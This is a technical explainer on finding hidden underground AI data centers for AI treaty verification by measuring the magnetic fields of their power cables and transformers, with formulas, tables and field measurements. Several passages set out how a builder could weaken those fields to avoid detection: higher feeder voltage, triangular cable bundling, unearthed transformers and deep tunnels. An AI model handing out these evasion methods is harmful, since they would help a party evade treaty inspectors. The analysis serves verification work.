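# Detecting hidden AI data centers by the magnetic fields of their power supply

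## Hidden compute sites and the current they need

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of computer chips that train and run AI models. A large one draws as much power as a town. The power arrives as alternating current, which produces a magnetic field around every cable and transformer that carries it. The field alternates at the same frequency as the current, 50 or 60 cycles per second, and soil and rock barely weaken a field that changes so slowly. Someone with a magnetometer (an instrument that measures magnetic fields) could therefore, in principle, detect the power supply of a data center hidden from cameras by standing above a buried cable or flying over it. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this on a hidden computing site, so the evidence for it comes from calculations and from measurements that engineers and military researchers made for other reasons.

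Interest in the method comes from proposals for international agreements that would limit the training of the most powerful AI models. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are, and a party could cheat by putting some of them underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that cheating from the seabed would be hard, largely because training hardware needs a lot of hands-on maintenance. Data centers in mines and excavated cavities are far easier to maintain, can use off-grid power, and can be built under the cover of mining or civil works. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspect sites among the ways to find undeclared clusters. Images work best on what stands in the open, especially the rows of cooling equipment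 beside a data center. Building in a cavern removes much of this visible evidence, but the data center still needs electricity.

### From the grid to the chips

Voltage pushes electric charge through a conductor, as pressure pushes water through a pipe. Current is the rate at which the charge flows, measured in amperes. Power, in watts, is voltage times current, so a 2.3-kilowatt kettle on a 230-volt European socket draws 10 amperes. Grid current alternates, flowing one way and then back. It completes 50 of these cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe and most of Asia and Africa, and 60 in most of North America. Transformers hum because their steel cores flex twice in each cycle.

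Large loads draw alternating current through three conductors, with each current a third of a cycle behind the one before. When the three currents are equal in amplitude, they are called balanced three-phase current and sum to zero at every instant. Whatever flows in along some of the conductors flows out along the others, so the site needs no heavy return wire. The three magnetic fields also largely cancel at a distance, which makes them much harder to detect.

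A site that draws tens of megawatts usually connects to the grid at high voltage, through an overhead line or buried cable called a feeder. In Britain, 132 kilovolts (kV) and 33 kV are common levels, and other countries use similar ones. A substation at or near the site lowers the voltage with transformers. A transformer is a pair of coils on a shared steel core. Alternating current in one coil induces a voltage in the other, and the ratio of turns in the two coils determines how large that voltage is.

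*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes the rest of the chain at a Meta data center with 150 megawatts (MW) for computing. After the voltage conversion, grid power enters main switchboards rated at around 3 MW each. The site has five buildings with four halls each, and each hall has three of these switchboards, for a total of sixty. Smaller switchboards below them supply panels rated at up to 197.5 kilowatts, enough for three or four racks of 36 chips. Each rack has a power supply with rectifiers, circuits that turn alternating current into the direct current that chips use, at a loss of about 4%.

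Rectifiers convert the alternating current to direct current, so the chips themselves contribute almost nothing at 50 or 60 hertz. The rectifiers can distort the current they draw, adding harmonics, which are currents at whole multiples of the grid frequency. The power supply often includes batteries too. The much smaller cluster in *Green500* (2026), with 84 servers of four chips each, takes its power over four three-phase lines, some of them through uninterruptible power supplies that bridge short outages.

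According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, companies connect their data centers to the grid, build their own power plants, or do both, usually with diesel generators as backup. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own gas-fired power and connect to the grid later.

### From chips to megawatts

The literature on AI agreements uses two different conversions from chip count to power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 MW. An H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware with the performance of one H100, an AI chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. These figures work out to about 1,000 and 1,300 watts per chip, respectively,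 although both papers cite the same document.

The document is the datasheet for the DGX H100, NVIDIA's server with eight of the chips. It lists a maximum power of about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. At that rate, a hundred thousand chips draw 127.5 MW, which rounds to 130. Ten thousand draw 12.75 MW, which Koopmanschap and Barten seem to have rounded down to 10. This barely affects their argument, because they sort facilities by factors of ten. But anyone who uses 10 MW for ten thousand actual H100s will get a current about a fifth too low.

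The boundary of the measurement matters more than the rounding:

- The chips alone draw about 700 watts each, since NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* gives 5,600 watts as typical for a board of eight. Ten thousand need 7 MW.
- Complete servers, with processors, memory and fans, bring the total to 12.75 MW at most.
- Network switches and supporting servers add some more. In the Meta planning figures, 150 MW is enough for 108,000 H100s, which works out at 13.9 MW per 10,000.
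- Cooling and other overheads come on top. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical ratio of 1.3 between the power of a whole facility and that of its computing equipment, which brings the total to about 18 MW.

The feeder has to carry the last of these, unless the site generates some of its own power. These are planning values and rated maxima, so a real cluster will often draw less. An operator can also cap the chips' power. *Green500* tested H100s at limits of 350, 500 and 700 watts. A cap slows the chips, but it reduces the current without removing any of them.

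Newer chips each draw more power. Meta's 150 MW cluster holds about 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. For the next generation, Vera Rubin, NVIDIA gives a maximum of 227 kilowatts per rack of 72 chips, or 3.15 kilowatts per chip. Its product page describes the system as in full production. The Next Web (2026) reports a letter of intent between the cloud company Nscale and Microsoft for about 430,000 Vera Rubin chips and 1.35 gigawatts, which works out to nearly the same figure, 3.14 kilowatts per chip. Ten thousand of these chips would need more than 31 MW, before counting most of the cooling.

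Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that a GB200 does 2.4 times the training work of an H100, which works out to about 750 watts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*, updated in August 2026, gives a higher figure for a Texas site with B200 chips. It estimates 253,000 H100-equivalents on 262 MW for computing, or 1.04 kilowatts each. Part of the gap probably arises because Epoch AI counts peak performance, while Meta projected training speed. Epoch AI also works from satellite images and company disclosures rather than meter readings. With cooling included, the two figures suggest roughly 0.9 to 1.35 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the feeder. So 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents is a fair estimate for recently installed hardware, even though it comes from a datasheet for an older server.

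Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the power needed for a fixed amount of computing halves roughly every eighteen months. If a treaty sets its limit in H100-equivalents, the smallest feeder that inspectors have to find will carry less power each year.

### From megawatts to amperes

The current in each conductor of a balanced three-phase feeder is

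I = P / (√3 V)

where P is the power and V the voltage between any two of the conductors. The √3 comes from the geometry of the three phases. Each conductor stands at a voltage of V/√3 relative to the neutral point and so delivers I × V/√3, and three of them together deliver √3 × V × I. The formula assumes that current and voltage rise and fall in step. Where they are slightly out of step the current is higher, by about 5% at a power factor (the engineers' measure of this) of 0.95.

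A site drawing 50 MW could run roughly 37,000 to 55,000 H100-equivalents, based on the figures above. Its supply would carry 219 amperes per phase at 132 kV or 875 amperes at 33 kV. The table gives calculated currents per phase for other loads. An engineer would split a current of thousands of amperes over several parallel cables.

| Load | At 11 kV | At 33 kV | At 132 kV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 MW | 315 A | 105 A | 26 A |
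| 10 MW | 525 A | 175 A | 44 A |
| 50 MW | 2,624 A | 875 A | 219 A |
| 130 MW | 6,823 A | 2,274 A | 569 A |

The smallest load in the table matters because of distributed training, in which several distant clusters work on one model. Scher and Thiergart consider a violator who splits 100,000 H100s among twenty sites of 5,000. Each site would need about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes, which they judge too small to be of much use in finding secret data centers. They mean that such a load is hard to distinguish from thousands of similar ones. Their argument does not settle whether an instrument can sense 105 amperes in a cable underfoot.

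Magnetic field strength is measured in tesla. A hospital MRI scanner works at 1.5 to 3 tesla, a refrigerator magnet reaches a few thousandths of a tesla at its surface, and the Earth's field is around 50 millionths of a tesla (50 microtesla). One ampere in a single long, straight wire produces 0.2 microtesla at a distance of one meter, and the field grows in proportion to the current. At 219 amperes, such a wire would produce 44 microtesla at one meter, close to the strength of the Earth's field, and at 875 amperes four times as much. A real feeder produces a much weaker field because the fields from its phases partly cancel. The Earth's field is nearly steady, so a stationary instrument can separate it from the feeder's field, which alternates 50 times a second.

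A magnetometer responds to amperes, and the voltage of the cable has no direct effect on the reading. This is why voltage matters to detection as much as power does. For the same cable layout, doubling the voltage weakens the field exactly as much as switching off half the chips. Someone who wants to hide a 50 MW site can run the feeder at 132 kV instead of 33 kV and cut the current to a quarter, with no loss of computing. The price is thicker insulation and bulkier switchgear, plus a high-voltage substation that has to fit into the cavern or stand somewhere near it. (Thicker insulation also pushes the three conductors further apart, which makes their fields cancel less well and gives back some of the gain.)

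An inspector also needs to know the voltage to work out a site's power from the current. A current of 219 amperes delivers 50 MW on a 132 kV cable but only 12.5 MW on a 33 kV one. Grids use a handful of standard voltages, so each current matches only a few possible power levels, though these differ widely.

At 400 volts, a typical level for equipment in a building, 50 MW corresponds to about 72,000 amperes in each phase, divided among many conductors inside the site. The feeder carries far less current but should be easier to sense, an inference that so far rests on geometry. It may run for kilometers, perhaps only a meter or so down, while the conductors in the cavern are short, lie close together, and are separated from the surface by the whole depth of rock.

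### Finding a feeder, tracing it, and knowing what it feeds

Finding a feeder means detecting a magnetic field at 50 or 60 hertz and inferring that a loaded power cable lies below. Whether an instrument can detect the field depends on the current, the cable's depth, the layout of its conductors and the instrument's noise. A search of any inhabited area will find many power cables, almost none of which supply a hidden data center.

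To trace a feeder to a site, a searcher follows its magnetic field along the ground until the cable ends or turns downward. This is difficult because cables branch, run beside other cables and pass through substations where a dozen circuits meet. It is much easier if the searcher starts from a known substation and can compare the cables with the utility's maps than if the search starts on an empty hillside.

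Showing that the site computes is harder still. Data centers draw a high, steady load around the clock, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, large refrigeration plants and continuous-process factories do too. Faster changes in the load might help to identify AI training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use the fact that the chips in a large training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the whole site's power pulse. In their simulations, a meter on the site's supply detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no effort to hide, with false alarms in 1% of cases. This method assumes that the inspector knows where the site is and has a meter on its supply. A magnetometer on the surface would have to recover the same pulse from a much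 weaker and noisier signal.

A search for a feeder would miss a site with its own generator. Scher and Thiergart point out that American naval reactors produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and they think a state could covertly set up power on that scale for a distributed training run. If the plant were in the same cavern as the chips, the only heavy cables would be the short ones between them, under the same rock.

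## Calculated fields of buried cables and transformers

If a hidden site draws power from the grid, the magnetic field above its feeder can be calculated from the current, the spacing of the conductors and the distance to them. A 60-hertz wave is 5,000 kilometers long (Zaffanella, 1994, *Magnetic Field Management for Overhead Transmission Lines*), so an instrument a few kilometers from a cable is at a small fraction of a wavelength. At that distance, the field rises and falls with the current, and the formulas for steady currents hold at every instant. Engineers quote alternating currents and fields as effective (root-mean-square) values, about 30% below the peaks.

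### From one wire to three

A long straight wire carrying a current I produces, at a distance r, a field of

B = μ0 I / (2πr)

where μ0, the magnetic constant, is 4π × 10⁻⁷ in SI units. The field circles the wire and has no component along it. For one ampere at one meter, the formula gives the 0.2 microtesla mentioned earlier. Twice the distance gives half the field, which is a slow decline. A single ampere would still produce 2 nanotesla (nT, billionths of a tesla) at 100 meters.

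The current has to get back, though. Suppose a second wire carries the same current the other way and lies a distance s further from the instrument. The two fields oppose each other, and what remains is

B = (μ0 I / 2π) × (1/r − 1/(r + s)) ≈ μ0 I s / (2πr²)

when r is much larger than s. With the wires 10 centimeters apart, 99% of the field cancels at a distance of 10 meters. The remainder also declines faster, so that twice the distance now gives a quarter of the field.

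Three balanced phases behave like this pair, with a different factor in front. Picture three conductors in a flat row, s apart, with the instrument off one end of the row. If all three were at exactly the same distance, their fields would sum to zero, because their currents do. One outer conductor is slightly closer than the middle one and the other slightly further, which leaves the difference between the two outer currents, multiplied by s/r². Two equal currents a third of a cycle apart differ by √3 times either of them, so

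B = √3 μ0 I s / (2πr²)

Engineers also bundle the three cables in a touching triangle, where s is simply the outer diameter of one cable. Each conductor is then equally close to the other two, and the factor falls from √3 to √1.5:

B = √1.5 μ0 I s / (2πr²)

Zaffanella's primer, written for American utilities, gives both results in milligauss (one milligauss is 100 nT), and they match those above after conversion. It also gives a formula for any arrangement of the three conductors, which replaces √3 s or √1.5 s with √((a² + b² + c²)/2), where a, b and c are the distances between the conductors.

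These formulas are approximations for distances of more than about three conductor spacings. Zaffanella tests the flat formula on an overhead line with 1,000 amperes per phase and 9.15 meters between conductors. At 32.5 meters from the middle conductor, the formula gives 3.0 microtesla and the full calculation gives 3.2, an error of 7%. The error falls to about 1% at 46 meters to the side of the line. For a buried cable with conductors 10 centimeters apart, the approximation is good even at the ground surface.

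Far from a flat row, the field swings back and forth along one line, while around an equilateral triangle it rotates once per cycle at constant strength. A single-axis sensor picks up 71% of the rotating field whichever way it points in the plane perpendicular to the cable.

### Transformers and the equipment in a cavern

A transformer is a compact object rather than a line. From far away, its stray field looks like that of a small loop of current:

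B = μ0 m / (4πr³)

where m, the magnetic moment, is the current times the area of the loop and the number of turns. The formula gives the field to the side of the loop, and along its axis the field is twice as strong. Twice the distance leaves an eighth. The steel core keeps most of a transformer's field inside, so the moment depends on leakage around the windings and on the layout of the leads, and no general formula supplies it. As an illustration, a stray moment of 1,000 ampere-square-meters (A·m²), equal to 1,000 amperes around one square meter, would produce 100 nT at 10 meters and 0.1 nT at 100 meters.

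The same formula can test whether the feeder is easier to sense than the cavern. Seventeen switchboards of 3 MW, the size that Ardestani and colleagues describe at Meta, would serve a 50 MW site. At 400 volts, each carries about 4,330 amperes per phase. Suppose this current runs through 20 meters of flat busbars (solid metal conductors) with 2 centimeters between phases. The moment is then √3 × 4,330 × 0.02 × 20, or about 3,000 A·m², and the field at 100 meters is 0.3 to 0.6 nT. Seventeen such runs, all parallel and close together, would produce 5 to 10 nT. Real runs would point in various directions and sit in steel housings, so their combined field should be much weaker.

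So at the same distance, the equipment in a cavern may well produce a field at least as strong as the high-voltage feeder's. The feeder is easier to sense only because it comes closer to the instrument. With 300 meters of rock above the cavern, even the seventeen parallel runs would produce less than 0.4 nT at the surface. The field directly above a feeder 1 meter down is over ten thousand times stronger, as the next calculation shows. If the builder brings the feeder in through a tunnel as deep as the cavern, the feeder is no longer easier to sense.

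### A 50 MW site on a 132 kV feeder

Take the 219 amperes per phase of a 50 MW site at 132 kV, and let the three cables lie in a triangle with 10 centimeters between their centers. The balanced part of the field is then

B = √1.5 × 0.2 × 219 × 0.1 / r² = 5.4 / r² microtesla

with r in meters. One meter above the cable this is 5.4 microtesla, about a tenth of the Earth's field. At 100 meters it is 0.54 nT.

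Real phases are never perfectly equal. Whatever part of the current does not cancel within the cable, and returns by another path such as the ground, is the net current. It acts like a current in a single wire and falls only as 1/r. If it amounts to 1% of the load, or 2.2 amperes, it adds a field of 0.44/r microtesla. That is a small correction at one meter, but at 100 meters it is 4.4 nT, eight times the balanced part. The two are equal where

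r = √1.5 s / n

with n the net current as a fraction of the load. For n = 0.01 and s = 0.1 meters, this crossover comes at 12 meters.

The table gives calculated fields for the feeder and for a transformer with the stray moment of 1,000 A·m² assumed above. The values don't include any effect of the ground.

| Distance | Balanced part | 1% net current | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 54 nT | 44 nT | 100 nT |
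| 100 m | 0.54 nT | 4.4 nT | 0.1 nT |
| 1 km | 0.005 nT | 0.44 nT | 0.0001 nT |

An aircraft 50 meters above the cable would be exposed to fields of about 2 nT from the balanced part of the current and 9 nT from the net current. The two fields add as vectors whose directions change during each cycle, so the total may be smaller or larger than the net-current field alone.

The field beyond the first dozen meters therefore depends on the net current, which is the least certain number in the calculation and can't be looked up for an unknown cable. A net current of 0.1% of the load would produce 0.44 nT at 100 meters, slightly less than the balanced currents produce, while one of 4% would produce 17 nT.

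Overhead lines are less sensitive to net current. Their conductors are meters apart, so the balanced currents produce a strong field, and the net current's field exceeds it only far from the line. Zaffanella gives the example of a line with 500 amperes per phase and 20 feet (6.1 meters) between phases. At 300 feet (91 meters), the balanced currents produce 120 nT, while a net current of 20 amperes, 4% of the load, produces 50 nT. Burying the line brings the conductors together and removes most of the balanced field, but it doesn't change the field of a given net current.

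Voltage also affects the two parts differently. At 33 kV the current is four times as large as at 132 kV, but the conductors can lie perhaps 5 centimeters apart. The balanced part at 100 meters is then 1.1 nT, only twice as strong as at 132 kV, while a 1% net current produces 17 nT, four times as strong. Raising the voltage to hide a site therefore weakens the field at a distance, where the net current dominates, by nearly the same factor as it reduces the current.

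### Where net current comes from

The part of a cable's magnetic field that falls as 1/r depends only on the total current through a circle enclosing the cable and all its metal parts. Current that flows out along a phase conductor and back along the same cable's metal sheath adds nothing to this total, so only current that returns outside the circle contributes.

The first factor is an imbalance between the phases. EMFs.info's *Balance within circuit*, from a website of the British electricity industry, explains that transformer connections even out most of the difference between the loads on the three phases. The remaining imbalance comes largely from the transmission system, whose three phases have slightly different impedances (opposition to alternating current). Engineers describe the result as a zero-sequence current, which flows in the same direction in all three phases and is typically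 a few percent of the load current. They conventionally state it per phase, so 1% in each phase totals 3% before any of it returns in the sheath.

Zero-sequence current also needs a return path from the site to the grid. If the site's transformer has no connection to earth on the feeder side, only the three phase conductors lead into it, so their currents must sum to zero and the load causes no net current. Small currents remain because an insulated cable always passes some current from each conductor to its sheath, and a sheath earthed at two distant points also picks up stray currents from other sources. A careful builder could still push the zero-sequence share well below 1%, so an inspector could not rely on the few percent that is usual on transmission lines.

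If there is a path through earth, the current divides between the sheath and the ground. The split depends on bonding, the way engineers connect the sheaths to earth. With the sheaths earthed at both ends, much of the current can return inside the cable, and its field cancels again. With the sheaths earthed at only one end, they cannot carry the return current, so it flows through the ground or along a separate earth wire. On long routes engineers often cross-bond the cables, swapping the sheath connections between phases at intervals. Benato and Dambone Sessa (2014), in *Ground Return Current Behaviour in High Voltage Alternating Current Insulated Cables*, find that the ground return depends on the resistance of the cross-bonding boxes, the earthing resistance of the substations and the resistivity of the soil. They also argue that simplified methods miss how the ground return varies along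 the cable. Surveys of two neighbouring stretches may therefore find different net currents under the same load.

Cable sheaths or shields can carry current even when the circuit has no net current. Lunca, Vornicu and Sălceanu (2023), in *Numerical and Analytical Analysis of the Low-Frequency Magnetic Fields*, modeled 20 kV cables with metal shields earthed at both ends. With the cables in a triangle, 319 amperes per phase induced about 21 amperes in each shield. With the cables in a flat row, 352 amperes per phase induced between 45 and 64 amperes. When their phases are taken into account, the shield currents add up to almost exactly zero, even in the flat row, because current that flows out along one shield returns along the others. Applying the formulas above to the published currents shows that the shield currents weaken the distant field by about 2% for the flat row and 0.3% for the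 triangle.

The assumed net current of 1% of the load is a reasonable middle value, but a real feeder's could be several times higher or lower. *Evaluation of the power frequency magnetic field generated by three-core armored cables* (del-Pino-López, Cruz-Romero and Bravo-Rodríguez, 2024) reports a net current of less than 3 amperes, or 0.4% of the load, in the armor of a 132 kV cable carrying 745 amperes per phase in a laboratory. Zaffanella's figure of 20 amperes on 500, or 4%, is an illustration and not a measurement, and Zaffanella notes that there is little information on the size and variation of net currents.

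Local low-voltage networks tend to be much worse balanced. According to IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, return current in these networks leaves the neutral wire through interconnected neutrals and multiple earth connections. The outgoing and returning currents then take different routes, so their magnetic fields do not cancel. A street of houses can have a substantial net current for its size.

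Harmonics can add to it as well. The three phases are a third of a cycle apart, which is a whole cycle at three times the grid frequency, so their third-harmonic currents are in step and do not cancel. The measurements in Zaffanella's primer fit this. Outside the strip of land reserved for a transmission line, the third harmonic was 0.5 to 3% as strong as the 60-hertz field, but for net currents on distribution lines it was 6 to 55%. A transformer without an earth connection on the feeder side blocks this harmonic too.

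Most ways of weakening a cable's magnetic field reduce only the part produced by balanced currents. Twisting the conductors makes this part fall much faster than 1/r² but does not reduce the 1/r field of a net current. *Evaluation of Human Exposure to Magnetic Fields Generated by Electric Power Systems* (Kandia, 2013) describes twisting as standard for medium-voltage cables. Another method is to split the load between two circuits and reverse the order of the phases in one of them. The fields that remain after each circuit's phases partly cancel then oppose each other, and the total field falls as 1/r³. On real lines, according to EMFs.info's *Power law*, a difference between the two circuits' currents brings back a 1/r² field, and any net current brings back a 1/r field. In Zaffanella's example, the balanced currents of two overhead circuits arranged in this way produce as little as 30 nT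 at 91 meters, while the 20 amperes of net current still produce 50 nT.

### What soil and rock do to the field

Soil and rock could weaken the field in two ways. Magnetic material would divert it, as a transformer's core does, and conducting material would oppose it with induced currents. *Summary of Methods for Measuring Electrical Properties of Geological Strata* (Epp, Mittra and McCormack, 1988) largely rules out the first. It treats the permeability of the ground (its response to a magnetic field) as equal to that of empty space, apart from local deposits of magnetic minerals. The report was written for US Army engineers who wanted to know how well rock protects underground facilities against electromagnetic pulses.

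That leaves the induced currents. Their effect depends on the skin depth, the depth at which an alternating field in a conducting medium has fallen to about 37% of its surface value. The definition that Epp and colleagues use becomes, in convenient units,

δ = 503 √(ρ/f) meters

where ρ is the resistivity of the ground in ohm-meters (Ω·m) and f the frequency in hertz. The table gives some calculated values. The resistivities of the two granites come from the compilation by Epp and colleagues, and the others are rounded typical figures.

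| Material | Resistivity | Skin depth at 50 Hz | Skin depth at 600 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seawater | 0.2 Ω·m | 32 m | 9 m |
| Wet clay | 10 Ω·m | 225 m | 65 m |
| Average ground | 100 Ω·m | 710 m | 205 m |
| Wet granite porphyry | 4,500 Ω·m | 4.8 km | 1.4 km |
| Granite from Azerbaijan | 300,000 Ω·m | 39 km | 11 km |

Water accounts for most of the difference in resistivity. The same granite porphyry has a resistivity of 1.3 million Ω·m when dry. Rock deep underground is seldom dry, and it is cracked and layered, so a single resistivity value for each rock type is only a rough guide.

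Currents induced in the ground have a negligible effect on the 50-hertz field of a cable buried 1 meter deep. For a cavern 100 meters down, they would reduce the field at the surface by roughly 13% in average ground, about 36% in wet clay, and 2% or less in granite. At these frequencies, rock weakens the measured field mainly by keeping the instrument farther from the source. Lowering a feeder from 1 meter to 100 meters reduces its balanced field at the surface by a factor of 10,000, even in perfectly insulating rock.

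### When the current returns through the ground

The ground does matter for the net current, because it is part of the circuit. A direct current would spread very widely through the earth, but an alternating current stays closer to the cable because the shared magnetic field keeps the return current near the outgoing one. Engineers often model the spread-out return as an image current, which flows in an imaginary wire deep below the cable. *Power law* puts the depth of this wire at 230 meters in ground of 10 Ω·m and 720 meters in ground of 100 Ω·m, both very close to the skin depth.

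Cable and image together form a pair like the one at the start, but with a spacing of hundreds of meters. For a shallow cable and an instrument on the surface, simple geometry gives

B = (μ0 I / 2πr) × D / √(r² + D²)

where I is the net current and D the depth of the image. Close to the cable the second factor is nearly 1, and the field is that of a lone wire. At distances well beyond D it becomes D/r, and the field falls as 1/r². So the 1/r law holds out to roughly one skin depth and then gives way.

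For the 50 MW feeder in average ground, the correction at 100 meters is 1%. At 1 kilometer the imaginary-wire formula gives 0.26 nT, compared with 0.44 nT for a lone wire. The formula overestimates the loss at this range because it treats the return current as a single wire, while the real return current is spread out and lags behind the current in the cable. A full solution for uniform ground gives closer to 0.4 nT. By 10 kilometers both methods give a tenth or less of the lone-wire field. In granite the return current weakens the field noticeably only at much greater distances, so the field of a net current can keep falling as 1/r for kilometers.

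Even where both parts of the field fall as 1/r², the net-current part is still almost 60 times as strong as the balanced part in the simple model. The net current is a hundredth of the load current, but it flows around a loop 720 meters deep, while the phases lie 10 centimeters apart.

Burying the cable a bit deeper does not prevent current from returning through the ground. *Ground Return Impedance* (1929) showed that the impedance of a buried wire with earth return hardly depends on its depth. To reduce this current, a builder has to change the bonding or the transformer connections.

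*Balance within circuit* compares the measured fields of an overhead line with three calculations. The first includes only the load currents, the second adds the inequality between phases, and the third adds the currents in the earth wire and the ground. All three fit reasonably well within about 100 meters, where the field was above roughly 100 nT, but only the third matches over the whole range of distances. For a buried cable, the third calculation should become necessary at a much shorter distance, because the field from the cable's balanced currents is much weaker.

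### Direct-current feeders

A builder could also bring power to the site as direct current. A direct-current feeder has two conductors with equal and opposite currents, so the formula for a pair applies. Delivering 50 MW at 100 kV between the conductors takes 500 amperes. With a spacing of 10 centimeters, the field is 10/r² microtesla, or 100 nT at 10 meters, 1 nT at 100 meters and 0.01 nT at 1 kilometer. This is about twice the balanced part of the 132 kV feeder's field, and nonmagnetic rock does not shield steady fields.

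The magnetic fields of direct-current feeders are nevertheless harder to recognize than those of alternating-current feeders. In a laboratory test of drone navigation, Vasiljević, Martinović and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of two-wire power line UAV localization based on the magnetic field*, flew four magnetometers near two wires that each carried 31 amperes at 50 hertz. They fitted the readings with a 50-hertz wave for the wires' field plus a constant for the Earth's field. With a direct-current feeder, the constant would include both fields.

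At 100 meters the searcher would then be looking for 1 nT in a background of 50,000 nT. The Earth's field drifts by tens of nanotesla over an ordinary day, and magnetic minerals can change it by hundreds over a short walk. A second, stationary magnetometer can record the drift for subtraction, but it can't remove the effect of the minerals, which are fixed in place like the cable. A long, narrow anomaly may come from a cable, a steel pipeline or a seam of magnetic rock. The surest test would be to survey twice at different loads and compare the results, but a data center that runs at nearly constant power offers few chances to do this.

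Imbalance would make detection easier here too. If 1% of the 500 amperes returned through the earth, it would produce 10 nT at 100 meters. Some direct-current links can run on one conductor, with the whole current returning through the ground, but anyone trying to hide a cable would avoid this because it would produce 1,000 nT at the same distance.

The converters at each end also add a ripple to the direct current, which produces a small alternating magnetic field. The twelve-pulse converter, a common type for high voltages, produces twelve small pulses per grid cycle, so its ripple is at 600 hertz on a 50-hertz grid or 720 hertz on a 60-hertz one. A ripple of 1%, or 5 amperes, would produce 0.01 nT at 100 meters if it flowed out along one conductor and back along the other. This is a hundredth of the steady field, and filters can reduce it further, but it has a known frequency at which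 the Earth's field and the geology contribute almost nothing. Newer converters switch thousands of times a second, which moves much of the ripple to frequencies where filters work better and the ground absorbs more.

Direct current hides only the stretch between the two converters. An ordinary alternating-current cable or line still has to carry the same 50 MW into the converter station at the grid end. The builder also needs a second converter station, or some other way of stepping the voltage down, at or near the cavern.

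## Measured fields of cables, transformers and substations

Engineers have measured the magnetic fields of many working cables and substations, usually to check public exposure or predict effects on marine animals. They took most of these readings much closer to the source than a searcher could count on getting. The readings can still be used to check the formulas for balanced currents and to estimate roughly how large net currents are in practice.

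### Buried high-voltage cables

Dearing, Buroni and Smyth (2014), in *EirGrid Evidence Based Environmental Studies*, surveyed power lines, two buried circuits and three substations for Ireland's transmission grid operator. They took readings 1 meter above the ground at set distances from each source and noted the load at the time. They could not find out how deep the cables lay, and they located each one by using the meter to find the strongest field.

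On 6 September 2012, a 220 kV circuit in Dublin carried 229 to 241 megavolt-amperes (MVA, equal to megawatts when current and voltage are in step). That works out to 600 to 630 amperes per phase. The day's three sets of readings fit an inverse-square law closely:

B = 58 / (x² + 2²) microtesla

where x is the horizontal distance from the cable in meters. The formula gives 14.5 microtesla directly above the cable, 2.0 at 5 meters, 0.56 at 10 meters and 0.14 at 20 meters, all within 10% of the average readings. The 2 in the formula is the height of the meter above the cable, which puts the cable 1 meter underground, and Dearing and colleagues give 1 to 2 meters as the usual depth. The 58 is what three balanced conductors would produce in a flat row with about 27 centimeters between them.

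The field of a 110 kV circuit carrying 110 to 115 amperes per phase fits the same law out to 12 meters, where the readings stop. This fit suggests a depth of about 1.6 meters and a spacing of 36 centimeters.

Both spacings are much wider than the 10-centimeter triangle assumed for the 50 MW feeder in the earlier calculation. With the same 219 amperes, circuits laid like the Irish ones would produce a balanced field four or five times as strong, or 2 to 3 nT at 100 meters instead of 0.54 nT. The field from a 1% net current would equal the balanced field at roughly 50 or 60 meters instead of 12. An inspector looking for an ordinary transmission cable therefore depends less on net current than the earlier example implies, although a builder trying to hide a data center would choose the triangle.

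The table compares the Irish readings with values that EMFs.info's *Distribution cables* gives as typical for Britain. The British values may be calculated rather than measured. All fields are in microtesla.

| Cable | Directly above | 5 m | 10 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish 220 kV, 600–630 A, measured | 14.4–15.8 | 2.0–2.4 | 0.54–0.61 | 0.13–0.15 |
| Irish 110 kV, 110–115 A, measured | 2.0–2.3 | – | 0.12–0.15 | – |
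| British 132 kV, flat row, typical | 9.6 | 1.3 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| British 132 kV, triangle, typical | 2.4 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| British 11 kV, twisted cores, typical | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

At 132 kV, cables laid in a flat row produce about four times the field of cables laid in a triangle. The arrangement alone accounts for a factor of only 1.4, and the rest presumably comes from wider spacing in the flat row. The 11 kV cable has the weakest field directly above the cable, but at 20 meters its field is three times that of the 132 kV triangle. Its field comes from net current, so it falls only as 1/r.

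Some of the Irish readings are less regular. On 8 September, when the 220 kV circuit carried about 350 MVA, the readings at 5 meters were twice what the formula predicts for that load, but those from 15 meters outward were fairly close to the prediction. Dearing and colleagues list changes in load during a survey, uneven ground and meter error among the reasons for scatter. An error of a meter or two in position would have the largest effect near the cable.

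Burying a circuit changes where it is easy to detect. According to the Health Council of the Netherlands' *High voltage lines and health* (2007), the field in a narrow strip above a shallow cable can exceed that of an overhead line, but beyond about 10 meters it is weaker. In the Irish survey, the strongest reading above the 220 kV cable was 26 microtesla, compared with 5 under the 220 kV overhead lines. At 25 meters, a single-circuit overhead line carrying 244 amperes per phase produced 0.86 microtesla, while the cable produced less than 0.1 with two and a half times the current, so the line's field was about 25 times as strong per ampere.

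Running a cable deep underground removes the strip of strong field above it. EMFs.info's *Underground transmission cables* notes that utilities sometimes run cables through tunnels ten or more meters down, and that the field at the surface is often weaker than the background from other sources. Twenty meters above the Irish 220 kV cable, the fitted formula gives about 0.14 microtesla. That is still a strong signal for a good instrument, but it no longer stands out from the background in a town.

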